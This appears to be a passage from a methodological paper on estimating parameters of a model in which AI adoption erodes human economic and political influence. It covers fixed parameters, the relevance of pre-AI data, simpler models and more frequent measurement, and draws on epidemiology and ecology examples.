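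The last item matters because a fixed value can be wrong without widening any interval. If adoption and economic losses follow straight lines, fixing the direct effect 0.1 too low makes the estimated coupling 0.5 too high but leaves the reported standard error at 0.19.

### Clinical knowledge and social knowledge

Epidemiologists can often check parameter values, such as the length of an illness, against evidence from outside the model. The polio estimate of 1.6% to 2.0% is consistent with a 1953 study that used antibodies to find unnoticed infections. Even when epidemiologists disagree about a value, as the Haiti teams did, they agree that it is positive, and more observations of patients could narrow the range.

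Yang and colleagues had to fix the feeding rate of young fleas relative to adults, which their main data hardly constrained. Changing this ratio from 1 to 0.001 changed the log-likelihood by only about one unit. They chose 1 partly because simulations with 0.001 produced far fewer young fleas than the researchers had counted. They had left these counts out of the fit, so the counts provided extra information about the ratio.

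A coupling between the economy and politics can't be observed in a single person, so the nearest equivalent might be a study of how voters in one town responded when a factory closed. Such a study could support a prior for voters' short-term response, but the coupling in the disempowerment model also includes lobbying, tax revenue and the state's need for workers. A factory closure in one town changes a national government's finances very little, so a precise estimate from the study could give a misleadingly narrow prior for the whole coupling.

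### Do the decades before AI count?

Older data are statistically useful because the adoption term was zero before AI, so it could not be confused with the coupling. They also include recessions and recoveries, which provide reversals that a steady decline lacks. A ten-point drop in economic influence that lasts five years gives a standard error of about 0.45, and five such episodes would reduce it to 0.20. Five three-point drops of the same length would give 0.67, about half of 1.32.

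Supporters of this approach could add that many channels are not specific to AI. People who lose their income have less money for campaigns and less power to strike, whether a machine or a foreign factory replaced them. If a coupling describes these channels, there is no obvious reason for it to change when the cause of the income loss changes.

The objection is that workers who lost jobs in past recessions lived in states that still needed workers and taxpayers. If AI removes that need, past couplings will underestimate the damage. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. But these governments still need soldiers and officials, so AI could reduce the need for people much further than oil has. Oil-rich states also differ from other states in many ways besides oil.

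An analyst can treat old data as partly relevant by modelling the AI-era coupling as the old coupling plus an unknown change, with a prior centred on zero for that change. The table combines a standard error of 0.20 from earlier decades with one of 1.32 from the AI era.

| Standard deviation of the assumed change | Standard error of the AI-era coupling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
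| 2 | 1.10 |

The precision depends almost entirely on how much change the analyst allows. The size of that change can't be estimated from data from before AI, and the AI-era series is too short to estimate it well. An analyst who takes the disempowerment thesis seriously should allow for a large change, in which case the older data add little precision. Those data are still useful for testing whether any coupling existed before AI, because if a theory predicts one, it should be detectable in a century of data that includes recessions and wars.

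### Fewer parameters

Simplifying the model leaves fewer unknowns to estimate from the data. If all six couplings are equal, the three domains share one size of process noise, and the sizes of the observation noise are set using outside information, the number of unknowns falls from 18 to eight. Estimating a single coupling would show whether losses tend to spread between domains, but not which link is strongest, which someone choosing between protecting jobs and protecting elections needs to know.

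A coarser time step can also help. Auger-Méthé and colleagues warn that parameters may be impossible to estimate if the model's time step is too fine for the observations. For example, annual indices can hardly determine the daily rates in a simulation of firms and voters, even if daily steps may make it more realistic.

Leaving out a real effect is more dangerous than leaving out detail. With the straight-line trends used earlier, a direct effect of 0.4 is indistinguishable from a coupling of 2. Fitting a model without the direct effect would therefore give a coupling that does not exist, with an interval from about 1.6 to 2.4, and we could not detect the mistake with a criterion such as the AIC.

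### More frequent measurement

Averaging monthly readings can reduce observation noise. If each reading has an independent error of 0.3, the average of 12 has an error of about 0.09. In the best case for a single coupling, errors of 0.3 in the annual political readings raised the ten-year standard error from 0.51 to 0.75, and monthly readings could undo most of that increase. But if the same experts rate a country every month and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 ratings carry only about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

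Frequent readings also give a better estimate of process noise. If measurements are exact, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 32% with 20 yearly changes and 9% with 240 monthly changes. Frequent readings can also show which domain changed first after a sudden event, such as a government replacing much of its staff with AI within a few months.

More frequent readings of a slow decline add almost no information about the coupling. Dividing a year into 12 months divides both the expected political change and the variance of the random shocks by 12, so 12 monthly changes contain the same information as one yearly change. The 1.32 figure already assumes exact measurements, so more frequent readings would not improve it unless they captured short-term movements that annual figures miss. Even a daily index started in 2026 would not cover a 20-year decline until 2046.
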